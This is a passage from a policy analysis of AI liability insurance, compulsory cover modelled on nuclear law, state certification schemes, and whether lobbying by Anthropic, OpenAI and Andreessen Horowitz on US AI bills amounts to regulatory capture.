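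A mutual insurer would also need to know what had gone wrong at its members' companies. It could make cover conditional on reporting lawsuits, near misses and customers banned for fraud. Toolmakers could then block a fraudster whom another member had already caught. But companies may be reluctant to tell competitors about their failures, and a victim's lawyer might obtain the reports and use them in court. Congress made the doctors' database confidential and reporting to it compulsory. A voluntary mutual can promise its members confidentiality, but a judge could still order it to hand over documents.

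Admission standards would help reduce adverse selection. A mutual could require voice-cloning companies to check consent, verify customers' identities and keep records of use. Members would have a reason to enforce these rules, since they would pay for one another's carelessness. But they would also have a reason to keep out a promising competitor, and a large developer that supplied the starting capital might expect a say in admissions.

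If the mutual paid out 60% of its premiums in claims, as in the earlier examples, it would have to charge a firm with a 1% risk about $16,700 a year for $1 million of cover. For an application builder with $1 million in revenue, that is 1.7% of revenue, a smaller share than the average doctor pays. If the voice-cloning company had a 10% risk and the same revenue, it would owe $167,000, or 17%. Safer members could subsidise it, but low-risk doctors refused to subsidise obstetricians, and software companies would probably refuse to subsidise toolmakers.

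Start-ups would also be awkward members because many close within a few years. A retiring doctor can buy tail cover, but a bankrupt start-up will not, so its claims-made policy would not cover a victim who claims after it has closed. The mutual could solve this by including the price of tail cover in every premium from the start, so that surviving firms would pay for failed ones.

A mutual of frontier developers would be quite different, since it could have only a handful of members and would mainly cover catastrophes. Trout favours one that covers the few largest developers for losses that ordinary policies exclude, but he does not expect it to form unless the law requires those developers to carry insurance.

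## Compulsory insurance and certification

Most countries require drivers to carry liability insurance, and a government could require the same of AI firms. Victims would then have an insurer to collect from, and a start-up could no longer undercut its competitors by leaving other people to pay for the harm it caused. But a start-up that could not find or afford a policy would have to close.

### What a requirement does to small firms

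A government can require a firm to own a minimum amount of assets, or to have insurance and assets that add up to a minimum. Shavell compared these two rules in his 2005 paper. In his model, a person gains g from a risky activity, spends x on care, and causes harm h with probability p(x). The activity is worth having if:

g ≥ x + p(x)h

A judgment-proof person, whose assets y are smaller than h, faces a lower bar of x + p(x)y and takes too little care.

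An asset requirement keeps out people whose assets fall below a set level, but it doesn't make anyone more careful. It also excludes some people whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks, so Shavell finds that the best asset requirement is always lower than the harm.

Compulsory insurance can let more people take part in an activity than a minimum asset requirement does, because a premium is much smaller than the full harm. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100 of harm and is worth $5 to some people and $15 to others. To keep out the people who would gain only $5, the government must require assets of $50, which also excludes anyone who would gain $15 but owns less than $50. Full insurance costs $10, so it still deters those who would gain $5 but admits anyone who would gain $15 and has $10 to spend.

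Insurance makes people more careful only if the insurer can see how careful they are and charge accordingly. Otherwise they pay the same premium whatever they do and have less of their own money at stake.

The example of the two hospital suppliers shows how this affects competition. Each can halve a 2% yearly risk of $100 million of harm by spending $0.5 million. The table shows each company's expected yearly cost under strict liability, assuming that insurers pay out 60% of premiums in claims and that a company with enough assets may rely on its assets instead of buying a policy.

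| Rule | Company worth $10 million | Company worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | $0.2 million | $1.5 million |
| $100 million of cover, and the insurer can check precautions | $2.17 million | $1.5 million |
| $100 million of cover, and the insurer cannot check | $3.33 million | $1.5 million |
| $100 million of assets | Excluded | $1.5 million |

If insurance is not compulsory, the small company keeps its advantage of $1.3 million a year. If it must insure and the insurer can check its precautions, it has a disadvantage of $0.67 million, which is the insurer's expenses and profit. If the insurer cannot check them, the small company has no reason to take them, and its disadvantage grows to $1.83 million. Small firms therefore have more to gain than large ones from insurers that can test AI systems cheaply.

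Shavell thinks compulsory insurance will not wrongly exclude a firm that can borrow against its future profits, since a lender will advance the premium if the business is worth it. This may be true of a start-up with investors, but it hardly applies to a developer that gives its model away. He also finds that such requirements tend to do more harm than good when the victims are the firm's own customers, who can take the risk into account before they buy. The case for compulsory cover is therefore stronger for the voice-cloning company, whose victims are strangers, than for a company selling automated legal advice.

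His model assumes that care changes the chance of harm. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assumed instead that care changes the size of the harm, and found that a complete ban on people who could not pay for it might then be best. A voice-cloning company can reduce both, since a consent check makes fraud less likely and a limit on how many voices each customer may clone reduces the harm from fraud.

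### A mandate for frontier developers only

Trout opposes a broad, shallow mandate, under which many developers and deployers would have to carry about $100 million of cover and insurers could choose their own exclusions. He expects insurers to compete for the new customers by charging too little, wait for claims to learn the real risk, and exclude catastrophes. With so many clients, they would do little to make any one of them safer. The richest companies, such as Google, would insure themselves through captives (insurers they own), while a dental practice with a booking chatbot would have to buy a policy.

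Under his alternative, only developers at the very frontier would have to insure, and only against specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high credit rating. A captive insurer that covered only its owner would not count.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives two reasons for banning captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A captive is unlikely to challenge its owner's decisions, and smaller competitors could not afford one. Without a ban, he warns, these competitors would be "left out in the cold", uninsured or paying exorbitant premiums. The ban would therefore protect the smaller frontier developers from the largest.

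Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic risk for 6% to 10% of the policy limit a year, whereas cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. He expects nobody would sell cover much beyond $500 million. He would therefore encourage frontier developers to form a mutual, as doctors did, and threaten to make insurers offer cover jointly, at a higher price, if the developers did not. American antitrust law gives insurers wide exemptions but does not allow boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse a competitor.

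The developers would pay the premiums. At 6% to 10% of the amount insured, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. That is at most 0.4% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion. But for a new frontier developer spending $333 million a year, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, costs would rise by 36% to 60%. Application builders and deployers would pay nothing directly, though model prices might rise slightly.

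Trout suggests that if smaller developers also had to insure, the required cover could grow with their activity. This would make insurance affordable for them, but a developer with few customers can still release a dangerous model. In his 2024 paper, Trout accepted that liability creates barriers to entry, but replied that scholars expect the industry to produce natural monopolies anyway. Even if they are right, start-ups that hope to compete would still face those barriers.

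### How nuclear insurance works

The model for much of this is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs what American nuclear operators owe the public after an accident. It has three layers, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission:

1. The operator of each site buys $500 million of private insurance. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million.
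2. If the damage is greater, every operator in the country pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, whoever caused the accident. With 95 reactors, this comes to about $15 billion. A surcharge of up to 5% can follow.
3. The industry's liability stops there, at a little over $16 billion. Congress then decides whether to give the victims more.

Reactor operators pay for the second layer of coverage only after an accident, and then at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2024). After a severe release of radiation, they must also give up most of their legal defences. In return, nobody else in the supply chain has to compensate the public.

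Trout's 2024 paper recommends the same kind of *exclusive* liability for frontier developers. This would benefit application builders, because the victims of a catastrophe could not sue them. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the liable company can usually recover its losses from others by contract, so application builders could still bear some of those losses.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches an AI version of the nuclear scheme, in which private insurers and the AI industry would bear the first layers of a catastrophe and the government would bear the rest. The proportions it gives are illustrative. According to the paper, losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private markets without exceeding what they can pay, and losses above roughly $50 billion would be all but uninsurable. Part of the money could come from catastrophe bonds, whose buyers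 earn high interest but lose some or all of their investment if the disaster happens. These bonds are expensive, though, and make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market.

### A developer worth $50 million

Suppose a developer worth $50 million had to join the nuclear scheme as it stands. It could afford the first layer at nuclear prices, about 2% of its worth a year. But $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year at the prices insurers quoted to Trout for AI, which would bankrupt the developer within two years.

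The firm could not afford the second layer. If another company caused an accident, the firm would owe $158 million, three times its worth, and a single yearly instalment would take half its assets.

The rule for dividing an industry pool could matter more to a small developer than the pool's size. Suppose an AI scheme had the same $500 million first layer and a $20 billion industry pool above it. If ten developers shared the pool equally, each could owe $2 billion. If they shared it in proportion to revenue, a small developer with $5 million of the industry's $100 billion in revenue would owe at most $1 million.

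Nuclear law exempts small operators, those with reactors below 100 megawatts, from the second layer. They need only $4.5 million to $74 million of cover, depending on the reactor's size and how many people live nearby. The law caps each operator's total liability at $560 million, and the government pays whatever the insurance does not. For some reactors with a thermal power of between one and ten megawatts, federal regulations (eCFR) require $2.5 million of cover.

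At AI insurance prices, $4.5 million of cover would cost the small developer at most $450,000 a year, so this exemption would keep it in business. But a small reactor contains less radioactive material than a large one, whereas a small company's model may be as dangerous as Google's. The taxpayer could owe up to $555.5 million for a developer with only $4.5 million of insurance.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* raises another possibility, making the rest of the industry pay any damages that a bankrupt developer cannot. This would protect victims without charging small developers in advance. But the largest companies would be guaranteeing the debts of their smallest competitors, and would have a strong reason to want those competitors supervised or out of the market.

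### Whether caps and backstops subsidise large firms

Critics call the nuclear cap an unjustified subsidy, because it spares operators the full cost of the worst accidents. The same charge applies to AI. If the harm is H, the cap is C and a firm owns A, an accident costs the firm less with the cap than without it by:

min(A, H) − min(A, C)

Suppose a catastrophe causes $100 billion of harm and the cap is $16 billion. The cap saves nothing for a developer worth $50 million or one worth $10 billion, because bankruptcy already limits their losses to less than the cap. A developer worth $500 billion saves $84 billion. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the cap is worth $84 million a year to the largest developer.

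A liability cap helps only firms whose assets exceed it. Trout proposes setting the cap well above what any developer could pay and requiring insurance up to that level. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful. But no private insurer would sell anything close to $200 billion of cover, so the government would have to provide most of it.

A government backstop can also be a subsidy, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that governments already rescue important industries and disaster victims for free, and that promising help in advance would let them charge for it and demand better security. The paper notes that the US government has made a modest profit from the Price-Anderson Act, but it considers the federal backstop for terrorism insurance a pure subsidy that may have made policyholders less careful.

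The profit from Price-Anderson is weak evidence that the government charged enough. The Congressional Research Service notes that no accident has ever exceeded the first layer. The largest, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million. The Fukushima accident in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. A similar American accident would have had a liability limit of $47.3 billion, and Congress would have had to decide who paid the other $43 billion.

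After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families well before any court had decided who was at fault. A government backstop that charged each AI developer a fee based on its risk could provide similar early payments to people harmed by AI without favouring the largest companies. If the fee were too low, the largest companies would gain most because they have the most assets to lose.

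### Whether insurers make good regulators

Most arguments for compulsory insurance assume that insurers will make their clients safer. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt this because of the record of cyber insurance. For years, cyber insurers relied on long annual questionnaires that clients filled in themselves. Premiums depended largely on crude facts such as a company's size and industry, so a client gained little by improving its security.

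After an attack, insurers sometimes provided lawyers who stopped forensic investigators from sharing their findings with the client, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This reduced the client's liability but made another attack more likely.

Trout accepts much of this but thinks that insurers have improved. Many now scan clients' systems continuously and refuse cover to companies without basic protections such as multi-factor authentication. Even a crude premium rises with the amount of risky business a company does, so it can discourage a developer from expanding too fast. He recommends strict liability and compulsory disclosure of incidents to stop insurers from spending money on lawyers instead of safety.

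Trout's best example is nuclear power. In the 1970s insurers estimated that a reactor would have a serious incident about once every 400 years of operation, which was roughly right. The latest government report had estimated once every 20,000 years. But nuclear insurers cover fewer than a hundred reactors and employ engineers who inspect them. The research Trout reviews on pollution insurance suggests that such close attention matters. Insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but it had little benefit for small, frequent pollution and sometimes made companies more careless.

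Insurers give far more attention to policies above about $100 million, which is a good reason to limit an insurance mandate to frontier developers. A start-up that buys $1 million of cover can expect to fill in a form rather than receive a visit from an engineer, so it would pay the insurer's overheads without getting much help in return.

Insurers are likely to do worst with misuse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* favours a much larger insurance market but predicts that insurers will always struggle to price or control the criminal misuse of AI. Some scholars believe that ransomware insurance even encouraged attacks, since criminals knew that their victims could pay. Insurance is less likely to encourage voice-cloning fraud, because the pensioners it targets have no such policy.

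### Certification and legal protection

Certification could be a cheaper way for a small firm to prove that it took care. Several states have considered independent verification organisations, which are state-approved private bodies that check AI systems against a safety standard. Some of these proposals include a safe harbour, as American copyright law does for websites.

Connecticut has gone furthest of the three states considered here. Its governor signed an AI law on 14 May 2026, and a pilot scheme for verification organisations starts in July 2027, according to BABL AI, an auditing company. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations, and an outside evaluation will follow (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Fathom, the main campaigner for such schemes, describes verification as voluntary.

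Legal protection under Connecticut's law seems to depend more on following the rules than on buying a certificate. Faegre Drinker reports that courts will presume a company took reasonable care if it complied with the act. A company that breaks the rules also has a defence if it found the problem by attacking its own system, fixed it within 60 days, told the attorney general, and followed a recognised framework such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A small firm can download NIST's framework for free and follow it without hiring an auditor, though this takes staff time.

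Ohio's House Bill 628 would license verification organisations and create an advisory council in the attorney general's office (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). Courts would presume that verified companies had taken reasonable care, but a claimant could rebut this with evidence. A House committee held hearings in March 2026 but had not approved the bill by May (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 628*). California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, also offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits, but it did not become law that year.

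A presumption of this kind may protect the toolmaker less than it seems to, because the pensioner already has to prove carelessness in a negligence case. With the presumption, she might need stronger evidence, and the toolmaker might get a weak claim dismissed sooner and save on legal fees. The toolmaker would still lose if she could show that it had ignored an obvious danger.

Considered only as legal protection, certification is worth most to the companies with the highest expected legal costs. Nobody yet knows what verification will cost under these schemes, but suppose it costs an application builder $50,000 a year and halves its expected legal costs. If the builder has a 1% chance each year of a lawsuit costing $1 million, verification saves it $5,000 a year, much less than the $50,000 it costs. A frontier developer that expects $100 million of legal costs a year would save $50 million,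 so verification would pay for itself even at $1 million a year.

Certification could be worth more to a small firm as a way to win customers. According to Fortune, AIUC's co-founder compares its AI standard to SOC 2, a security certificate that helped start-ups win large companies' trust. If a $50,000 certificate won the builder a hospital contract with a profit of $200,000, it would be well worth buying. But customers must trust the certificate. More than 500 firms in the United Kingdom may already sell AI assurance, by some estimates, and few if any have official accreditation. A hospital that could not tell a good certificate from a bad one might instead buy from a large, established firm such as Microsoft.

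Full immunity would benefit certified firms much more than a presumption would. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against granting immunity in exchange for a certificate, because the certificate would replace liability insurance with something cruder. An insurer pays the victims, but a verifier that makes a mistake normally does not. If certified toolmakers were immune, the pensioner would recover nothing from them even if the certificate was wrong.

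A voluntary scheme may also become compulsory in practice. Logan Cullis of the American Consumer Institute supported Ohio's approach but warned legislators of this risk, according to Citizen Portal's *Testifier urges guardrails as committee weighs voluntary AI governance*, an AI-written summary of the hearing. Once most large companies have a certificate, a jury may see the lack of one as a sign of carelessness, and customers and insurers may insist on one. The $50,000 fee would then be a fixed cost of entering the market.

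## Regulatory capture: the accusation and the record

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry shapes rules for its own benefit at the public's expense. The best-known account of the idea is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new airline onto America's main routes since 1938.

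The theory of regulatory capture depends on who has a reason to lobby. Suppose a rule earns each of five AI companies an extra $100 million a year and costs 250 million people $2 each. Any of the companies would spend $10 million on lobbyists to get it, but hardly anyone would write to Congress to save $2.

AI regulation may be especially prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the technology changes quickly, companies understand it much better than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask for help from experts, many of whom work for the companies.

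A rule can favour large firms without regulatory capture. Google gained market share in the week after Europe's privacy law took effect, though it had not asked for the law. A company can also sincerely support a rule that benefits it. A developer that already pays for outside audits may believe that audits prevent disasters and also welcome the cost to its rivals.

Four tests help to tell these cases apart:

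1. Did the company seek the rule?
2. Did it shape the text?
3. Does the rule burden its rivals more than itself?
4. Is the public worse off?

A rule that meets only the third test shields established firms from competition unintentionally. If a rule meets the first three tests but makes people safer, the company has benefited from a good law. A rule must also meet the fourth test to count as capture, and that test is usually the hardest to settle.

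### How a company can gain from a rule that costs it money

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained the third test in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can profit from a new burden on its whole industry if the burden pushes up the market price by more than it pushes up the company's own costs. If the company keeps the same number of customers, Q, then:

change in profit = Q × (rise in price − rise in its own cost per customer)

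Suppose every firm selling a certain AI application must buy a $1 million audit each year. A large firm with ten million customers pays 10 cents per customer, while small firms with 100,000 customers each pay $10. If the small firms' higher costs raise the market price by $2, the large firm makes an extra $1.90 per customer, or $19 million a year. If the price doesn't change, the large firm loses $1 million a year, unless some rivals close and their customers switch to it.

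The best-known dispute of this kind is *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), in which a small mining company alleged that large coal companies had agreed with the union to impose high wages on the whole industry. The large companies used more machinery and fewer workers, so higher wages would hurt them less.

A large AI developer trying to use regulation to disadvantage smaller rivals would want expensive fixed duties that applied to everyone. It would oppose exemptions for small firms, because exempt rivals could charge less by avoiding audit costs. It would also be wary of strict liability for very large harms, since a firm with few assets could not pay most of the damages. These predictions can be compared with what AI companies have asked for.

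### Licences and the California bills

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. Critics saw this as an attempt to shut out competitors, and a licence is the kind of control over entry that Stigler had in mind. But Altman also said the rule should not slow down start-ups or open-source projects, and Congress never created the agency. Two years later he told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. A new administration may explain why his position changed, but the change does not look like part of a settled plan to keep competitors out.

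California's SB 1047 is a better case because the legislature passed it in 2024. The bill would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and it would have allowed the attorney general to sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it, partly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

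Anthropic mainly asked the state to stop policing safety plans before any harm occurred and instead hold companies liable if a catastrophe happened. The quality of a company's plan would then have helped a court decide whether the company had taken reasonable care.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described his work on the bill in a December 2026 post, which appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He recalls spending hours a day on it for several weeks while running a company of 500 people. He drafted several alternative structures and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. He also tried to soften other companies' opposition, but they decided that even the amended bill was too strict. He says one investor made extreme threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

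Anthropic did shape the text, according to its own chief executive. The third test is harder to apply. SB 1047's $100 million threshold spared almost every small firm. The bill might have weighed most on Meta, which let people download its models and could not control what they did next, so Anthropic could have gained at the expense of a far larger company. But most large AI companies did not see the bill as favouring them, and they had plenty of lawyers to assess it.

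The same is broadly true of SB 53, the weaker law that California passed in 2025. Anthropic endorsed it. Amodei says the company had earlier written a stronger draft that contributed to the bill, and that the bill's sponsors compromised so that at least one other large developer would stay neutral. OpenAI did not endorse the bill and asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had adopted the EU's code of practice or signed a safety agreement with a federal agency.

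SB 53 imposes its expensive duties only on large frontier developers, which is the opposite of what a company trying to burden small rivals would want. It could still favour one large developer over another, because a company that had already published a safety plan had less to do. But this gave Anthropic little advantage over OpenAI or Google, which had also published plans.

### The accusation against Anthropic

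In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said it was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Sacks is a venture capitalist and has a professional interest in how start-ups fare.

Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that Anthropic had tens of thousands of start-ups as customers, so it made no sense for the company to harm them.

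The exemption is a good answer for SB 53. Some state laws do reach start-ups, including California's rule on publishing summaries of training data, but Sacks's post gave no evidence that Anthropic had pushed for those. The point about customers is right for application builders, because a company that raises its customers' costs will sell less to them. It does not apply to smaller developers, especially those who give their models away, because they compete with Anthropic.

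Amodei addressed the accusation again in his 2026 post. He writes that he read some of the economic theory behind it while working on SB 1047, and concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics' application of it to AI makes almost no sense. He is hardly a neutral judge. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, also finds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and that large ones have more often used existing regulation to their advantage.

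It also warns that many other groups, including lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry, would try to influence an AI regulator. Lawyers defending their monopoly may be a bigger threat to a start-up selling automated legal advice than Anthropic is.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

A year after Sacks's accusation, Anthropic's critics were complaining that it wanted rules that were too weak. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out the main terms:

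- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block the model. No other agency could suspend it.
- Outside evaluators would register with the department and check the companies' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator, provided the fee did not depend on the result.
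- The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which would require evaluators to have a licence, whereas the draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected these evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft would require a court to consider the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm from leaving it on sale. Hashim did find parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

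Anthropic sought this bill and wrote it, so the first two tests are clearly met. The third is not, at least for small rivals. Inexpensive audits do little to keep competitors out, and the complaint was that the bill required too little of frontier developers, including Anthropic. Hashim thought the company was protecting itself from an executive branch that had already targeted it. That is a business interest, but it does not imply that Anthropic wanted to harm a competitor.

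Whether the public would have been worse off depends on the alternative. Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a frontier model. Amodei answers that an agency with unlimited power to block models need not follow any rigorous procedure, and so may end up approving more models than an agency that has to justify itself to a court. This is a reasonable point about routine approvals, but it is less persuasive about an emergency, when the harm could happen while a court case is being prepared.

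Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise the wording on state laws and pointed out that the draft preserved state common law on liability. The pensioner could therefore have sued the toolmaker as before. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino's statement and attacks it. Amodei later accepted that the override was too broad and that the company should not have made the text look like a complete bill. He says he had not read it himself because Anthropic did not intend it as a serious attempt to pass a law.

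### Liability shields

Capture can also mean escaping liability while competitors remain exposed, which gives a company the same advantage as raising their costs. Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions show how far large developers disagree about their own obligations.

| Proposal | What it would do | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Duty of care against catastrophes | Cautious support once amended | Opposed |
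| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Public plans for managing catastrophic risk | Supported | Asked for changes |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | Protection from liability for catastrophes | Opposed | Supported |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Yearly outside audits | Supported | Supported |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal (2026) | Outside risk reviews every 120 days | Supported | Opposed |

SB 3444 is the clearest attempt to limit liability. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), it would have protected frontier developers from liability when a model caused death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, even if somebody had used the model to make a biological or nuclear weapon. The protection would have covered careless developers, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not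 caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

The law professor Gabriel Weil called this approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, another law professor, told Munis that fault normally does not matter when a company's activity is highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. OpenAI said the bill would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses have the technology. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* described OpenAI's support as a change of tactics, since the company had until then mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

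This comes closer to capture than anything Anthropic has supported, because OpenAI sought the rule and may have influenced its text. According to the official summary, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer could comply by accepting the EU's safety requirements or through an agreement with a federal agency, much as OpenAI had proposed to Newsom the year before. The resemblance does not prove that OpenAI wrote the clause.

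On the third test, the shield covered only companies that had trained a frontier model. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly defined this as a model using more than 10^26 operations or over $100 million of computing. Suppose criminals hijacked a hospital's AI agent and caused $2 billion of damage. The shield would have protected a careless model developer, but the small company that built the agent on that developer's model could still have lost everything. OpenAI would also have given up very little in exchange, since California already required it to publish a safety plan.

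The bill would have left the public worse off unless its liability shield brought benefits that outweighed uncompensated catastrophes, and nobody has shown that it would. The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, the last action recorded.

The bill would have given Anthropic the same protection, but Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The theory of raising rivals' costs fits Anthropic best here, because it does not allow under-18s to use its Claude app, whereas OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT and already faces lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. But a rule that compensates injured children does not obviously leave the public worse off.

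OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's SB 315 before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). It requires an annual independent audit of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The companies then disagreed over Massachusetts, where the state Senate voted for a review of each developer's models at least once every 120 days. Donnie Fowler of OpenAI compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts one to taking the engine apart (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). OpenAI wanted other states to copy Illinois. Google also disagreed with Anthropic (The Information, *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*).

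If each Massachusetts review cost $5 million, three a year would cost 3% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue and 0.03% for one with $50 billion. The proposal could therefore favour the largest frontier developers over the smallest. OpenAI opposed it, which suggests that OpenAI, at least, did not expect to gain from it overall.

### Federal override of state laws

Large developers have also tried to replace state laws with a single federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz called for a ban again that September, as Lyons notes, and in December President Trump warned states not to regulate AI. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that several states were legislating anyway by the following June. One supporter of the Illinois audit law, quoted in *Pritzker signs landmark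 AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), blamed federal inaction on politicians who were "captive to special interests".

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports reactions to the three-year override of state laws in the Great American AI Act draft. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, broadly supported the effort but disliked its "aggressive auditing regime".

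A federal law that overrides state law helps small firms only if the state law applied to them. Removing California's rule on training-data summaries would save a start-up some work, but removing state audit laws for frontier developers would save it nothing, because it never had to buy an audit. A federal law that overrode those audit laws and put nothing in their place would benefit the largest companies, even if its supporters presented it as a way to spare start-ups 50 sets of rules.

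An override of state liability law would matter much more to victims. The White House has recommended against penalising developers for other people's misuse. If Congress turned that into a rule covering ordinary negligence claims, the pensioner would lose her small chance against the model developer, and perhaps her claim against the toolmaker too.

### The start-up investors' case

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large venture capital firm, argues that strict rules on AI would create a "liability cartel". Its *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* describes the cartel as a small group of established companies that can afford endless lawsuits while start-ups cannot. Such a cartel could form even if none of its members had lobbied for the rules, so this claim concerns the third test and does not depend on regulatory capture.

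The firm wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development mostly alone. It argues that prosecuting fraudsters is a more direct way to prevent fraud than making every toolmaker assess how somebody might misuse its product. Under its proposal, the law would presume that users are liable for what they ask an AI to produce. A claimant could overcome this presumption if the developer was clearly at fault, for instance because it had designed the product for wrongdoing. The firm would also give courts ways to dismiss weak claims early.

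Early dismissal would help small firms most, because it could spare them a long case like Veoh's. A presumption against suing developers would also protect those who release models for free and have no revenue to pay damages with.

Other proposals would help large companies more than a16z admits. It wants each defendant to pay only its own share of the damages, and believes this matters most to start-ups. But in the earlier example of a $2 million award, the rule would spare the model developer from covering up to $1.8 million that the toolmaker could not pay. A start-up would gain only if it had money and its co-defendant could not pay its share. Caps on damages also favour firms with large assets, though a cap could lower premiums for small firms that buy insurance.

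The pensioner would do badly because the presumed wrongdoer is the fraudster, whom nobody can find, and a voice-cloning tool with many honest customers was not designed for crime. The firm also suggests leaving some claims about AI development to government enforcers, who may have bigger cases to pursue than a $15,000 fraud.

Andreessen Horowitz makes its money from the companies it wants to protect. It says its funds last 10 to 20 years, which gives it a reason to want a market the public trusts. It has invested in the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and in Character.AI, but also in OpenAI, so it would profit from lighter liability for a very large developer as well as for small ones. These interests make Andreessen Horowitz an odd spokesman for small firms against big ones, though they don't make its argument about litigation costs wrong.

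A preference for existing law is not neutral either. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that the law has not settled whether AI companies are responsible for harm their models help to cause, or whether users share that responsibility. Until it does, relying on existing law means that victims must pay to find out in court.

### Insurers, auditors and campaigners

Insurers, as well as AI developers, could capture the rules. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, uses a definition of capture that includes regulators serving any special interest at the public's expense. Compulsory insurance would guarantee customers for insurers, including Trout's own employer. At the prices insurers quoted to Trout, requiring five frontier developers to buy $2 billion of cover each would bring in between $600 million and $1 billion a year in premiums. But insurers also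 told him they would not offer nearly that much cover, so they do not seem to be pushing hard for the requirement.

Auditors have a simpler interest. Rules that require audits create a market for them, and licensing rules protect auditors who already have licences. Strict licensing can therefore keep out cheap, competent auditors as well as careless ones. Anthropic's draft avoided that problem but created Bullock's, in which the auditor who asks the fewest questions wins the business. High audit fees burden small firms more, so lobbying by auditors can affect competition even when no AI company takes part.

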